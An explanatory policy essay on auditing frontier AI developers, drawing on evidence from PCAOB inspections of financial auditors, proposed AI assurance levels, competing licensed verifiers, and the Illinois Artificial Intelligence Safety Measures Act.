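Legislators who want stricter AI audits have few measured results to guide them. The strongest test, the Gujarat experiment, tested four reforms at once. The next best evidence comes from an American body that inspects the work of financial auditors. Several proposals for AI borrow from it, but nobody has measured how well they work at an AI company.

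### Inspecting the auditors

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its inspectors choose some of an audit firm's recent audits and check whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinions. They inspect the largest firms every year and others at least every three years, and the board must publish a report each time. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so research on the PCAOB can show how much inspections achieve when that arrangement stays in place.

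The effect of inspections is hard to measure within the United States because every auditor of a public company is subject to them. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, studied foreign companies that sell shares there. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect their auditors too, but some governments do not allow it. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might fail, and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than auditors it could not. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. The two groups of auditors had shown no observable difference before inspections began.

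Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways that affect audits. Auditors may also have issued more warnings only because they had become more cautious, although caution alone is a less plausible explanation for the change in clients' earnings.

In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2015) tested the caution explanation more directly. American auditors must give an "adverse" opinion if a company's controls, the procedures that keep errors out of its accounts, have a material weakness. These audits looked weak before 2010. According to earlier research cited in the paper, 68 percent of companies that later had to correct their accounts had received a clean opinion on their controls at the time of the error.

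In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on this problem. DeFond and Lennox examined 13,933 opinions issued by 102 audit firms over the next four years, and allowed for lasting differences between the firms. A firm issued more adverse opinions after inspectors had criticised more of its control audits. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion rose from 2.0 percent to 5.2 percent when the share of examined audits that inspectors had found fault with rose from 3 percent to about 39 percent. Criticism of other parts of a firm's audits had no significant effect.

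Auditors do not seem to have issued the extra adverse opinions indiscriminately. Companies that were misstating their accounts became more likely to receive one, and there was no sign that the increase fell mainly on companies with accurate accounts. Audit firms that had given more clients adverse opinions did not receive milder inspection reports afterwards. The largest firms' fees rose after critical reports, which suggests that their auditors did more work. The journal version, published under the same title (DeFond and Lennox, 2017), also found that criticism led to more adverse opinions.

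This research compares harsh inspection reports with milder ones, so it does not measure the effect of having inspections at all. The inspectors also did not choose audits at random, so the faults they found may not have been typical of a firm's work.

Investors seem to have found companies' earnings figures more credible after inspections of auditors began. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, compared auditors whose inspections started at different times, and found that share prices responded more strongly to a company's earnings announcements once its auditor had been inspected. If audits had improved as much as the other studies suggest, at least some of this extra trust was justified.

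Clients, however, did little to punish bad auditors. DeFond and Lennox cite a study in which American audit firms did not lose significant market share after unfavourable inspection reports. In interviews for another study, auditors said that clients took little interest in the details. The auditors cared because a bad report could hurt their pay and chances of promotion. Customers may not drive lenient AI auditors out of business either.

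Inspections also have to be repeated. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* examines audit firms' checks on their own teams. Teams rated favourably went back to their earlier level of effort, while teams rated unfavourably worked harder on later audits of the same client.

### A suspiciously good year for the largest audit firms

An inspector can become lenient too. In August 2026 the PCAOB published reports on the four largest audit firms, which audit companies worth about 80 percent of the American stock market. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) points out how quickly the results improved. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26 percent of the audits they examined in 2022 and 2023, 20 percent in 2024, and 8 percent in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37 percent to 5 percent in two years.

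The drop is too large to be chance. The audit firms may have improved, as they had been doing for several years. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The four reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The dates may differ because some firms had persuaded the board to remove findings. The post suggests that a laxer regulator explains the drop, but calls this speculation because the law keeps the process secret. Inspectors may also have picked easier audits to examine.

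A falling deficiency rate can mean better audits or worse inspections, and an outsider who sees only the rate cannot tell which. DeFond and Lennox found that auditors become stricter after criticism, so they may relax when the criticism stops.

### Stating how much an audit could have found

AI has no equivalent of the PCAOB, but an auditor can at least tell readers how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose, each corresponding to a depth of access and a kind of conclusion.

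| Level | What the auditor sees | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | For weeks or a few months: answers from several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few key staff | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
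| AAL-2, moderate | For months: part of the models' inner workings, samples of training records, past incidents, staff from several departments | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas not sampled, secret training runs, skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | For years: all models, all relevant records and staff, continuous monitoring | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
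| AAL-4, very high | Continuously: everything above, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call these costs very uncertain. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 and thought the two highest levels might be possible during 2027 with large investments.

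At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can catch a company that is careless or reports only its best test results. A company determined to deceive its auditor could probably still do so at any level below AAL-3. A customer who understands these levels will not treat a three-week test as proof that the company has no dangerous models elsewhere.

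The numbered assurance levels describe the auditor's confidence in the conclusion, not the safety of the company. An AAL-3 auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. But people are used to hotel star ratings, and might assume that a company with an AAL-4 audit is safer than one with an AAL-1 audit.

As with financial assurance, readers may be able to tell the levels apart only if the report compares them. An AAL-1 report should therefore explain what an AAL-2 auditor would have examined, for example by noting that nobody checked whether staff follow the written procedures. Nobody has yet tested whether readers of AI audits would respond to such a comparison.

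The levels rank audits by how much they can detect, but they do not tell readers how many unsafe systems would pass.

Brundage and colleagues also want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as a particular model version and set of safeguards. If one of these changed significantly, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until the auditor had reviewed it. Otherwise, a company could pass an audit, remove a safeguard a month later, and keep advertising the pass. The auditor would also have to draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refused access without a good reason.

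### A standards board and an auditor of auditors

Any fixed audit standard for AI will soon be out of date. Manheim and colleagues therefore propose a standing board that would develop audit methods and revise them as the technology changes. When programs like AutoGPT appeared, such a board could have told all auditors to start testing for multi-step plans. The board would also leave companies with fewer competing standards from which to choose the easiest.

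Frequent revisions to an audit standard can make passes from different years hard to compare. But a stable standard that no longer covers the main dangers would be worse, and auditors can state which version they used.

The history of control audits suggests that a good standard is not enough. The PCAOB introduced a revised standard for them in 2007, and its inspectors soon found that auditors were applying it badly. Adverse opinions kept declining until 2009 and started to rise after inspectors made these audits a priority. Companies' controls may have improved during the decline, but the regulators doubted that this fully explained it.

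Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. It could compete for experts by paying more than a government agency. It would write standards for a government to approve, inspect auditors' work, fine those who broke the rules and withdraw their accreditation. It could check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and seeing whether they reached the same conclusion.

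The suspicions about the PCAOB in 2026 show why the design of such a body matters. Brundage and colleagues want it to have several sources of money, many board members from outside the AI and audit industries, and more than one government with the power to appoint and remove board members. No single government could then weaken it by replacing the board. If the body also chose audits for inspection at random and published any finding that the board removed after an auditor objected, outsiders could judge whether a sudden improvement was real.

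### Licensed verifiers that compete for clients

Some people prefer several competing private verifiers to one powerful board. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described such a plan in 2023, and the nonprofit Fathom promotes a similar one. Under these plans, the government would set the outcomes that AI companies must achieve and license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check whether they do. Developers could opt in, and those certified by an IVO would receive partial protection from lawsuits. An IVO that failed to secure the required outcomes could lose its licence. California's SB 813 provides for IVOs but doesn't protect certified developers from lawsuits.

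The case for these plans is that officials are better suited to deciding how much risk the public should bear than to inventing technical tests for a technology that changes every few months. Private verifiers could move faster, and competition would give them a reason to develop better tests. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, hopes independent verifiers would also protect technical facts from political pressure. In Hadfield and Clark's version, a verifier could penalise a developer without dropping it as a client and losing the income.

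Scholl objects in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that verifiers would compete to be quick and cheap, because a developer that needs only a certificate has no reason to pay for a stricter examination than the licence requires. He compares verifiers to credit rating agencies, which had official approval but could lose clients if they were strict.

Governments may also hesitate to punish a verifier severely. The accountants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000. Scholl says governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left, and a state with only three qualified IVOs would face the same problem. He adds that customers may not demand strictness. Someone buying a building wants a thorough fire inspection because they would bear the losses from a fire, but a company buying an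 AI system may bear little of the harm the system could do to others, and might prefer a verifier that lets the system keep more features.

The government could assign verifiers to developers at random, as people have proposed for rating agencies. But Scholl points out that this would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. If verifiers receive clients whatever they do, they gain nothing from improving their tests.

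This is a serious problem for a plan that relies on competition for clients, but verifiers could instead compete on how many faults they find. Suppose an agency hid ten known faults in a test model and asked three verifiers to look for them. If the verifiers found nine, six and three, the agency could give them nine, six and three of the next 18 audits, and choose at random which developers each one examined. A verifier would then earn more by finding more faults, and developers would have no say in who audited them. The accuracy bonuses in Gujarat worked on a similar principle. Verifiers might become good at finding only the kinds of fault that the agency plants, so it would have to keep inventing new ones.

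### What Illinois will require

Illinois has chosen a simpler system. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The act covers companies whose models exceed a certain amount of training computation and whose annual revenue, including affiliates, is more than $500 million. Annual audits begin on January 1, 2028.

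Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have relevant expertise but does not need a state licence. The law does not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year.

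The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's rules on safety frameworks. A framework must describe how the developer identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and manages its internal use of them. The law does not define an acceptable level of risk, so a developer with a modest framework can pass by following it. The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Auditors must use "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI.

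The rules on disclosure are stronger. The auditor must see unredacted versions of the developer's published safety documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit. The report must explain the auditor's methods, describe any material deviations from the rules, assess the company's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Where it can do so safely, the developer must also describe what kind of information it removed and why. Readers could learn that an auditor had relied mostly on interviews, which they could not learn from a certificate alone.

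Checking the auditor's work will be harder. Developers can forbid auditors from copying, keeping or taking notes on documents, so the evidence behind a conclusion may never leave the developer's office. The law doesn't create a body to inspect the auditors, and it entitles state officials only to a redacted report.

A bad report has no automatic consequence. The developer can keep its model in use and has no deadline for fixing the faults. The state attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, but the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Skipping the audit carries the same maximum penalty, so a developer that expected a very damaging report might prefer to pay. But the law covers so few companies that a missing report would be easy to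 notice. Victims cannot sue under this law, but they keep their rights under other laws and might use a published report as evidence.

Illinois's audits will therefore test whether companies follow their own frameworks more than whether their models are safe. This is still useful, because a company that ignores its impressive framework will have to publish an auditor's account of the difference, but it may also encourage companies to write less ambitious frameworks. Illinois has adopted none of the main Gujarat reforms, which were assigning auditors, paying them from a common fund and repeating their tests.

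### What strict audits cost

A stricter audit may also fail more safe systems, in which case the extra strictness is worthwhile only when an accident would cause a large loss. In the earlier example, where 70 percent of systems are safe, the strict audit passed 98 percent of the safe systems and 20 percent of the unsafe ones. Suppose an even stricter audit passes only 70 percent of the safe systems and 5 percent of the unsafe ones. If deploying an unsafe system causes a loss of 4, the value per system audited falls slightly, from 0.45 to 0.43. If the loss is 20, passing the strict audit is not enough to justify deploying a system, so that audit has a value of zero, while the stricter one is worth 0.19.

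Audits can also fall behind releases. If a developer releases a new model every two months and an audit takes four, the auditor's report will describe a model that customers have already replaced. Requiring a completed audit before release would solve this problem but delay useful systems by months.

Few people are qualified to audit AI companies, and many of them own shares in such companies. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding all of these shareholders would leave too few auditors. They suggest that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, while others could take part if they disclose theirs. In other fields, auditors often have to limit how much they earn from any one client, typically to 10 or 15 percent of their fees. An AI auditor whose only clients were six leading developers of equal size would receive about 17 percent from each, which is above either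 limit.

Deep access raises the risk that trade secrets or the model itself will leak. To reduce this risk, auditors can work on the company's premises, use computers that it monitors, or divide the work so that nobody sees everything. Software can also let auditors test a model without seeing it, while hiding the tests from the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. All these precautions make an audit slower and more expensive.

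The expense matters most to small companies. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but 10 percent for one that earns $10 million. Illinois avoids this by exempting smaller developers, at the risk that an exempt developer builds a dangerous model.

Strict rules for auditors can also reduce the number of auditors. In 2024 the PCAOB lowered the standard for holding accountants liable, and Peirce (2024), then an SEC commissioner, argued that the change would drive people out of the profession for the sake of two or three extra cases a year. The PCAOB acknowledged that some firms might stop auditing public companies. Both were predictions, and Peirce opposed the rule, but losing far fewer auditors would cause a shortage in AI than in accounting.

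### Starting weak to build capacity

These costs are the best reason to begin with modest audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They warn that demanding more than auditors can deliver encourages auditors to cut corners. An auditor given an impossible examination and a deadline may certify work that nobody did, as many auditors in Gujarat did. A modest audit with an accurate label would be less misleading.

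Experience with modest audits does not necessarily prepare auditors for strict ones. People who spend three years sending questions to finished models learn little about searching a company's records for a hidden training run. Audit firms whose business relies on quick examinations may also oppose stricter audits that would make their methods obsolete. When Responsible Care added outside auditors after more than a decade, researchers found no clear improvement.

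A modest start is therefore easier to defend if some strict audits begin at the same time. Suppose there are 12 developers and 40 qualified auditors. A limited audit takes three people two months, and a strict one takes ten people a year. If the law required strict audits only, the auditors could examine four developers a year, leaving the other eight unaudited. With a mix, limited audits of all 12 would take 6 of the 40 person-years available annually, and strict audits of three developers chosen at random would take another 30. The remaining 4 could go towards training newcomers.

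Every developer would then face a one-in-four chance of a strict audit each year, which would give it a reason to be careful even if the limited audit is easy to pass. The strict audits would also show what the limited ones had missed. Fifteen comparisons in five years would be too few to estimate precisely what share of unsafe systems pass the limited audit, but probably enough to show if nearly all of them do.
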